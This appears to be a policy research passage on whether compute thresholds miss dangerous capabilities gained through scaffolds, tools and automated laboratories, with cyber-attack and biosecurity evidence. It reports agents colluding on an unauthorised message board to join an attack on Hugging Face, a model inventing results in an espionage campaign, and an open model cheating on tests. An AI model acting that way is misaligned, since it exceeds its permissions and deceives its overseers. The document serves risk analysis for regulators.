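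Donahue also collected 64 cases from public leaderboards in which the same model had run in two scaffolds. The median difference between the two scores was 16 points. Among the 44 cases with a published measure of the model's general ability, the difference was very slightly larger for stronger models. Most of the comparisons were between a scaffold built for the test and a generic one, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

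More recent results show a small and fairly steady gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Code beat Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, by 3.6 points with Opus 4.7, 4.3 with Opus 4.8 and 2.7 with Claude Fable 5. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so these differences cannot show whether the gain is shrinking or growing.

### Training a model inside its own scaffold

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives two possible reasons for the jump with Opus 4.5. One is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one. If so, the widening gap is a sign of absorption, because the model no longer needed the help that the older scaffold supplied. The other possible reason is that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code.

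A developer can do this by giving the model tasks with an automatic check, such as a faulty program and a test that fails, and having it work in the scaffold customers will use. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Over many tasks the model learns how that scaffold behaves, such as how its tools report errors and what a compacted history looks like. The resulting gain depends on both the model and the scaffold, and some of it may disappear when the model runs in another scaffold.

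A company that rents a model can rewrite the scaffold but cannot retrain the weights to suit it. Training a large model to suit a scaffold also means running it through many long tasks. The leaderboard's team therefore expects the companies that make models to have a lasting advantage over independent builders of scaffolds. Gains from this training are the easiest scaffold gains for a compute threshold to cover. The training updates the weights, so its compute counts toward the total under the European Commission's guidelines, and the firms best able to do it mostly train models above the thresholds already. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can fine-tune a small one on records from a scaffold, using far too little compute to trigger the EU's one-third rule.

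Public tests give mixed evidence on the size of the advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower in Google's Gemini CLI. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, on the previous version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 per cent in Claude Code and 74.7 per cent in an outside scaffold, Terminus-KIRA. In time-horizon tests, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for the model makers' own scaffolds. None of these comparisons separates the effect of joint training from the quality of the scaffold's design.

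### Longer tasks and larger models

Scaffold gains can also return when stronger models take on longer tasks, because the chance of an error grows with each step. The stronger model in the earlier example, at 99.5 per cent a step, finished 90 per cent of 20-step tasks. It finishes only 37 per cent of 200-step tasks, and a scaffold that catches half its mistakes raises that to 61 per cent. This 24-point gain is the same as the weaker model's gain on the short task.

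Hu and colleagues found this pattern when they moved from repairs to larger jobs. On ProgramBench, an agent must recreate a whole program, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. OpenCode helped weaker models no more than Mini-SWE-Agent did, and only the latest models gained consistently. Across all 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in Mini-SWE-Agent and 52.3 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.8. Helper agents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, and dedicated file-handling tools helped most. Compaction lowered both models' scores by 4 to 5 points, apparently because the summaries lost details that the agent needed later.

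Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained recent models specifically on repair tasks, because the industry focuses on them so much. If so, models would have absorbed the most scaffold gains on the tests that researchers most often use to measure absorption. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar division in mathematics, where detailed instructions and retrieval tricks that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary, while stronger models make more ambitious scaffolds possible. Any task longer than the model's maximum input will need some scaffold.

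Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested absorption. They ran a small model in a scaffold, recorded the runs and trained a second model, the student, to reproduce them in one pass without the scaffold. In their most realistic case, the scaffold had Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, attempt a competition mathematics problem many times and merge the attempts in stages. With 85 calls to the model, the scaffold solved 43.6 per cent of the problems, while a single attempt solved about 31 per cent. A student of the same size levelled off near 36 per cent, but one with 4 billion weights matched the scaffold.

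They also proved a version of this result for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. A scaffold can solve this problem by keeping a list of the points it has reached and asking a model only whether one point leads directly to another. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model of fixed depth that reasons only briefly can solve the problem alone for every network. The proof does not cover models that reason at length, and in a separate arithmetic experiment, a model that had learned to write out nearly every step matched the scaffold.

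On this evidence, a model can absorb a scaffold only if it is larger, which usually takes more training compute, or reasons for longer, which takes more running compute. Only the need for a larger model makes a training-compute threshold useful again. The student models were tiny by commercial standards and learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning on a large model might do better. But the result gives some reason to think that small models will keep gaining from scaffolds after larger ones have stopped.

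### The best model and the weaker model

The debate often confuses whether the best model needs an elaborate scaffold with whether a weaker model gains from one. In Jain's experiment, Sol did not need one, but Luna gained from one. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test marks a dangerous ability. A large model scores 90 in a simple loop and 92 in an elaborate scaffold, while a small one scores 50 and 82. The elaborate scaffold adds little to the large model's score, but it still raises the small model's score past the danger threshold.

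Weaker models can gain a great deal from scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an automatically built scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores above those of GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four tests in the study. GPT-5.4 might still have scored higher with a scaffold of its own.

Some of these gains are illusory. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined automatically improved scaffolds and found that overfitting and extra compute at run time accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of 21 cases. For models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion weights, the improved scaffolds became sets of fixed rules that never called the model. A complicated scaffold can also lower a weak model's score. Haiku's score on Starace's easier questions fell to 22.6 per cent when it had to write a full plan first.

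How much the best model gains from a better scaffold determines how far a regulator can trust a test of it. If it gains little, a score from one competent scaffold is close to its real ability, and a small safety buffer is enough. If it still gains on long tasks, the score is a lower bound and the buffer must be larger. The compute threshold works in both cases, because the model is above it and the developer has to test it anyway.

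How much scaffolds help weaker models determines what a compute threshold lets through. Where only strong models can use an elaborate scaffold, as on ProgramBench, the gap between large and small models widens, as Heim and Koessler suggested, and the threshold becomes a better filter. Where a scaffold supplies steps that the strong model already knows, as in Jain's experiment, weaker models catch up and the threshold misses more of them. The same threshold could work well for one danger and badly for another. Running a long intrusion into a defended network probably resembles rebuilding a program, while finding a single flaw that a test can confirm is closer to Luna's task.

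## Whether scaffolds bring smaller models to dangerous cyber capability

Researchers have tested scaffolds more thoroughly in cyber attack than in other dangerous fields. A direct test of a compute bound there would put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the best scaffold available and check whether it can do something a regulator would call dangerous, such as breaking into a defended network without help. Published tests cover only parts of this experiment. Some gave a small model better scaffolds but set it easy tasks, while others set hard tasks but mostly used models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

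### A small model with eight hours of computing

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion weights that anyone can download. The model is almost certainly below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because by the European Commission's formula, a model of that size would reach the threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens.

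The tasks were puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. In each one, the agent receives a description and usually some files, and has to recover a hidden string of text. Wei and colleagues kept 54 puzzles for improving the agent and 36 for testing it. In an ordinary scaffold that allowed 20 rounds per attempt, the model solved on average 58 per cent of the test puzzles in a single attempt, or about 21 of the 36.

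They then asked how far an attacker could improve this agent with no outside help and eight hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, which cost less than $36. The attacker could make more attempts, allow longer ones, have the model revise its instructions after a failure, fine-tune it on its own successes, or have it redesign the scaffold. Revising the instructions, which leaves the weights unchanged, worked best. It raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent, to at least 0.81, or about 29 puzzles.

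An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for language models. Eight hours therefore come to at most 8 × 3,600 × 10^15, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one 350,000th of the EU threshold. The lowest figure at which the European Commission's guidelines would treat someone who modifies a model as a provider is a third of 10^23 FLOP, more than a thousand times the eight-hour total, and the change would not trigger any other existing compute rule either.

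Part of the gain comes from how Wei and colleagues counted successes. The starting rate is based on one attempt per puzzle, while the best results count a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds, and eight hours were enough for up to 33 ordinary attempts or 15 with revised instructions. Counting this way is fair for an attacker who can recognise success and start again from the same position. In a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route. Wei and colleagues found the largest gains where the attacker could start over.

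The puzzles are also much easier than an intrusion. Each one is self-contained and has a definite answer, whereas AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps in sequence. If each step were only as hard as one of the puzzles and the agent had one try at each, it would almost never finish at a 58 per cent success rate per step, and would finish about once in 850 runs at 81 per cent. A real agent could retry some steps, but the real steps are also harder. The experiment shows that a few dollars of compute can make a small model much more reliable at school-level work, but that is some way below the level of ability that would concern a regulator.

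### One model in five scaffolds

Harder puzzles better show what scaffolds can add. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, May 2026) compared five scaffolds on 33 challenges from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition problems that range from very easy to very hard. All of them used alias2-mini, which the paper describes as a mid-level model. The paper also tested four of the scaffolds running side by side, first separately and then with a shared message board where each could post its findings.

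| Set-up | Challenges solved (of 33) | Total cost | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | 1.01 billion |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | 339 million |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 | 193 million |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | 294 million |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | 159 million |
| Four in parallel, no sharing | 17 | $7,322 | 1.44 billion |
| Four in parallel, shared findings | 19 | $5,480 | 1.08 billion |

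The weakest scaffold solved fewer than half as many challenges as the strongest, although CAI also had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per run. Sharing findings then added four challenges to the best single result. Seven of the eight authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company with an interest in showing that a combined system beats larger firms' scaffolds.

Four challenges is a small difference. When Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold on hard software tasks, 13 per cent of the results changed. At that rate, about four of the 33 results here would change, though changes in opposite directions would partly cancel. Running four scaffolds also gives the model four attempts at each challenge, and four attempts in one scaffold would probably have solved more challenges than one attempt did. The fairest measure of what sharing adds is therefore the gap of two challenges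 between the last two rows. Sharing also cut the cost by a quarter, which is harder to attribute to chance.

At the 200 billion active parameters assumed earlier, the running compute was about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a training run uses. Alias2-mini may or may not have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it can run on a customer's own machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues avoided a frontier model because it would have solved the easier challenges in any scaffold, leaving little difference between scaffolds to measure. A stronger model would therefore have provided much of the same improvement as the better scaffolds.

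### Stronger models in simple scaffolds

The converse experiment keeps the scaffold simple and uses stronger models. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) wrote a 630-line scaffold in which one part plans and another carries out each task. They tested it on a network whose weaknesses they compare to those of a badly maintained small or medium-sized firm, with the agent starting from a machine already inside. The agent took over the entire network in three of five runs with Claude Opus 4.7, and also in three of five with Google's much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

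Happe and Cito credit the models for this, and report that simpler scaffolds gradually replaced complex ones in their research as models improved. Their scaffold still provided something necessary. In pilot runs, the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent, which cannot manage a long history, got a first foothold but went no further, though they warn against generalising from one pairing of model and scaffold. They also cite earlier work in which more structured scaffolds helped smaller models attack several machines in sequence. This is the most worrying case for a compute threshold, and the Cochise experiments did not test it.

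The largest jumps in cyber capability have come from new models. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Earlier models had failed even with 100 million tokens, more than three times the smallest budget that has since been enough. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI placed at its Critical level, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

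Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Assuming the same model size, that is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, the same as in the eight hours Wei and colleagues spent on school puzzles. Even if the true figure is ten times larger, most of the difference in what the two systems achieved must come from the model.

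AISI warned that it had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, that no human defenders were watching, and that a fault in the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. It also said that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. This also applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the scaffold. Sol's failures on Zero Energy are good evidence that Astra is stronger, but weaker evidence that no scaffold could get Sol through it.

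### How far open-weight models trail

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, so the gap between open and closed models matters to regulators. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older.

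AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The gap therefore measures how much weaker the open models are in much the same set-up, not how much of that difference a determined user could make up with a better scaffold. AISI also considers the longer attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

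Later estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by Epoch AI. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses a figure of four to six months and expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

The open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading models on both The Last Ones and ExploitBench. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it about three months after AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used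 to test Astra, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average.

This is good evidence that a stronger model matters more than anything the testers did to the scaffold, but it doesn't show that compute makes the difference. AISI measures the gap in months, and an open model six months behind can still be far above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. If Kimi K3 used all of them on every token, it would pass the threshold after about 600 billion training tokens. Very large models usually use only a fraction of their weights at a time, but even if Kimi K3 used a thirtieth, 18 trillion tokens would be enough. It is therefore probably above the threshold, and its success on The Last Ones does not show that a model below the threshold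 can do the same.

GLM-5.3 raises the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it is the strongest open-weight model the security firm Irregular has tested, and that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used it to produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare its skill at building complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the other two results point the same way. None of the three sources establishes how much compute went into training GLM-5.3.

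In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Irregular also found that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. This is a reason to discount those scores, because an attacker working on a company's private software would not have that help.

### When a scaffold or a larger budget closes the gap

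Weaker models have done better in some tests. The security firm A Security ran seven models in its own scaffold of four cooperating agents, on web applications with 14 planted flaws each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

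The scaffold gave every model the same 100 leads, so it had already done much of the work of deciding where to look. The task was also short and easy to check, and weaker models gain most from a scaffold on such tasks. The difference between 93 per cent and the next-best score of 86 is one flaw out of 14, and A Security sells the system it was testing. The costs exclude finding the leads. Still, a stronger model seems to have little left to add on this kind of work.

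A larger token budget can also make up for a weaker model. Lyptus Research, in a study covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, found that open models trail the best closed ones by about 5.7 months. The best models' time horizon on cyber tasks has been doubling in the same period, so an open model's horizon should be about half that of the best closed one. Lyptus also found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4.

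If open models gain as much from extra tokens as closed models do, giving an open model five times as many tokens would more than make up its lag behind a closed model on the smaller budget. Someone using the closed model could also spend more tokens, but that would not make the open model less dangerous. Price is not a major obstacle. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

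More tokens do not always help. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled, despite having a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular attacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan together. A scaffold might fix a planning problem, as the planner in Cochise seems to have done for stronger models. It is much less likely to supply a missing attacking skill unless it includes a tool for it.

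### What orchestration added to strong models

Two real attacks show what happens when many instances of an already capable model work together. The first was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of Anthropic's account, a group that the company linked to the Chinese state built an orchestration framework around a commercial coding agent and used it to target roughly 30 organisations. The system did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

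Independent analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source. The new elements were the orchestration and the volume of work it allowed. The framework let a few operators pursue many targets at once, but it did not make the model reliable. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, which people then had to check. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on Anthropic's own service, which an open-weight model would not have done.

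The second case is the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI ran the agents on several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Unlike in the espionage campaign, where people designed the orchestration, these agents set up a form of it themselves. Testing each agent alone would therefore have missed part of what the group could do.

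Neither case shows what the same orchestration would do for a weak model. Both systems used models at or near the frontier of their time, and a compute threshold should catch such models. But the failures in July were in how OpenAI ran its models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the decision to disable safeguards and the inadequate isolation of the test environment, and reject the idea that the models had gone rogue. Any organisation that runs a capable agent, even one that has never trained a model, can make the same mistakes.

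## External tools and automated laboratories

Breaking into a computer network takes a model, a scaffold and a connection to the target. Making a dangerous chemical or pathogen also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a scaffold can supply some of these. A chemistry agent might look up a compound in a database, have a specialised program predict how it will react, and send instructions to a robot that mixes it. The model only has to choose the right tool and make a sensible request. The people who built the database, the program and the robot did the rest of the work, which doesn't count toward the compute used to train or run the model.

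Calculators and search engines, which produced some of the large gains in the 2023 estimates, mostly give a model information that people already have, but a laboratory can give it new facts. An agent can test a thousand mixtures to find which works best, while more training on existing text might never provide the answer.

### The first chemistry agents

In 2023, two research groups connected language models to chemistry equipment. One group described its system, Coscientist, in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023). GPT-4 planned each experiment, consulted the instruments' documentation and wrote the code that controlled them. Machines in a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely, then handled the liquids. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) calls Coscientist a milestone because it could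 design, run and analyse multi-step chemistry experiments. According to *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), its developers demonstrated it on six tasks.

The other system was *ChemCrow* (2023), which gave a language model 18 tools, including literature search, programs that predict reactions and a link to a robotic synthesis platform. The model chose a tool, read the result and chose again, the same basic loop that coding agents use. Its developers tried it on 14 cases, some of which involved making a chosen molecule. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that experts rated ChemCrow's answers 4.4 points higher than GPT-4's on a ten-point scale, and that it succeeded at every synthesis task. Fourteen cases are too few to show how often it would succeed on new problems, but the size of the gap suggests that the tools helped a lot.

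Chemists and biologists had also begun to build self-driving laboratories, in which software uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes A-Lab, which combined computer predictions with knowledge from the literature to choose inorganic materials for its robots to make, and SAMPLE, which ran repeated rounds of designing, building and testing proteins. Language models increasingly act as the interface to such laboratories, which reduces the need for software written for each task. This makes it easier to connect a general-purpose agent, but the agent's mistakes become more serious because a wrong command can damage equipment or endanger people.

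### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The best-documented recent case is a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells. They used a fluorescent protein as the test case so that a machine could measure the yield from its brightness.

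GPT-5 chose the contents of each mixture from a list of ingredients with prices, and designed plates that each tested 78 recipes four times alongside controls. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's software converted the accepted designs into instructions, and robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured the results. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next round. It also suggested new ingredients, and the staff bought those that were available to buy.

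Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates containing about 29,500 different recipes. The best recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, down from the previous record of $698, and the yield was 27 per cent higher. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for the six rounds, but the paper gives those figures as totals for the whole project.

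The comparison with the earlier record is indirect, because the $698 figure comes from another team's published results and Smith and colleagues did not rerun that team's recipe beside their own. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, which the paper describes as manual. Smith and colleagues also tried one of their best recipes on 12 other proteins, and only six appeared in amounts large enough to see on a standard test.

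Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols. After the first round, they changed some of the ingredient solutions because the robots were dispensing them unevenly. Cost and yield improved sharply in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 a web browser, a computer, more experimental data and the paper describing the record it had to beat. However, the staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new tools.

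The project probably used very little compute. If GPT-5 used a million tokens on each of the 960 candidate plates, the total would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP at the 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token assumed earlier, or 1/26,000 of the EU's training threshold. The token count is a guess, but even a hundred times as many tokens would bring the total to only 0.4 per cent of the threshold. Much of what GPT-5 learned came from almost 150,000 measurements, which no compute count includes.

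Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and the robots filled every well with only two sugars. Smith and colleagues partly credit the checking program for the low error rate. The laboratory controls that program and so could also use it to reject experiments that are possible but dangerous.

### Specialised biological models

An agent can also call a second model trained on biology, which learns from protein or DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that these models can predict, improve and generate proteins, genes and genome-length sequences. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the policy research institute RAND, reports that scientists have used trained models to design entirely new viruses,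 which infect bacteria and not people.

Biological models need much less training compute than the largest language models. xTrimoPGLM, the protein model in Hooker's example, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a seventeenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. If an agent ran on a general model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and called a biological model trained with as much compute as xTrimoPGLM, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The system would stay below the EU threshold even if the law added up the training compute of all its models.

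The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but California and New York did not copy it. The EU's systemic-risk rules apply to general-purpose models, so they probably do not cover a model that handles only protein sequences.

Two proposals for governing biological models rely on something other than compute. Chan and colleagues would tie duties to capability thresholds and spread them among everyone involved in biological AI. They argue that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intentions and access to a laboratory as well as on the AI. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, doubt that controls on the model can work, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so a filter that looks for known dangers will miss new ones. They would instead check the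 users, with a three-tier system inspired by the rules against money laundering.

Feldman and colleagues' point also weakens capability triggers for these models. A tester can try out a cyber attack in a simulated network, but someone usually has to make a newly designed protein to find out whether it works.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone with a good design still has to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help people do this. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use the internet but not language models. Participants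 received safety training but no instruction in the procedures, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts had predicted 27 per cent and experienced forecasters 12 per cent.

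So few people finished that the result is imprecise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary by the organisation that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change it. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

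The models seemed to help more with getting started and with simpler procedures. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When growing cells, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without models, and they did so about six days sooner. But for DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text cannot.

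These results contrast with the models' scores on written tests. A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's co-authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The physical skill that laboratory work requires explains only part of the gap. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations, which found that models frequently gave incorrect advice. Better models could correct that without any change in the laboratory, so the trial does not show that physical skill will remain the main obstacle.

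The trial also left out some obstacles that someone working alone would face. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. A model's advice might help with some of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over its design.

### What automation would change

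Automation could do some of the work that the novices found hard. Of the 42 people without models who grew cells successfully, five completed all three core tasks. If a machine had grown the cells for everyone, and the others had then done as well as those 42, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The same calculation for the group with models gives a rise from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent. Both estimates are probably too high, because people who failed to grow cells may have been less skilled overall. Even at these rates, most people would have failed at one of the other tasks, so machines would have to do nearly all the work to make completion likely.

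Laboratories are becoming more automated, though the Ginkgo experiment still needed experienced staff. An October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that cloud laboratories can cut some experiments from months to hours, but that people remain essential to oversee and carry out the work. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. A customer can therefore add thousands of experiments without adding many people, and the people still involved, some of whom are the most likely to notice that something is wrong, will see less of each experiment.

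Laboratory robots can help an agent recover from its own bad advice. A novice who follows a wrong instruction may lose days before realising it, and may not know what to ask next. In a closed loop, the agent receives the measurement and can change its plan in the next round. Hong and colleagues accordingly warn against applying their results to systems with extra scaffolds or tools that automate laboratory work. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends on how much a system could help people with basic technical training, which could differ greatly between an agent that gives advice and one that can order experiments.

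How soon this matters depends partly on how many such laboratories exist. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes one of the larger counts. A small number of labs would limit both what an attacker could rent and how many firms a regulator would have to watch.

### Controls at laboratories and suppliers

Suppliers and laboratories can refuse a dangerous order no matter which model wrote it, including an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. The most developed control is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy ready-made. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who is buying.

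On 5 November 2026 the US government replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years. The 2024 framework had also made screening a condition of federal funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department. The new policy adds independent testing of screening systems by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppliers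 previously vouched for their own systems.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy restricts which suppliers federally funded laboratories can buy the machines from. These rules are the closest the policy comes to licensing equipment, but owners do not need a licence.

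| Control | Status in the United States, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and checking buyers | Mandatory for purchases by federally funded life-science researchers, in phases until October 2027; optional for others |
| Locks on new benchtop synthesisers | Same |
| Locks on synthesisers already in use | Not required; the policy encourages trade-ins and buy-backs |
| Customer checks at remote laboratories | Proposed |
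| Licences for owning laboratory robots | Not part of the policy |

Privately funded companies and individuals are outside the policy, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes three American biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but saw weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the 50-letter minimum, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part in time.

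Other countries are working on similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements could spread because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Current practice presumably falls short of both goals.

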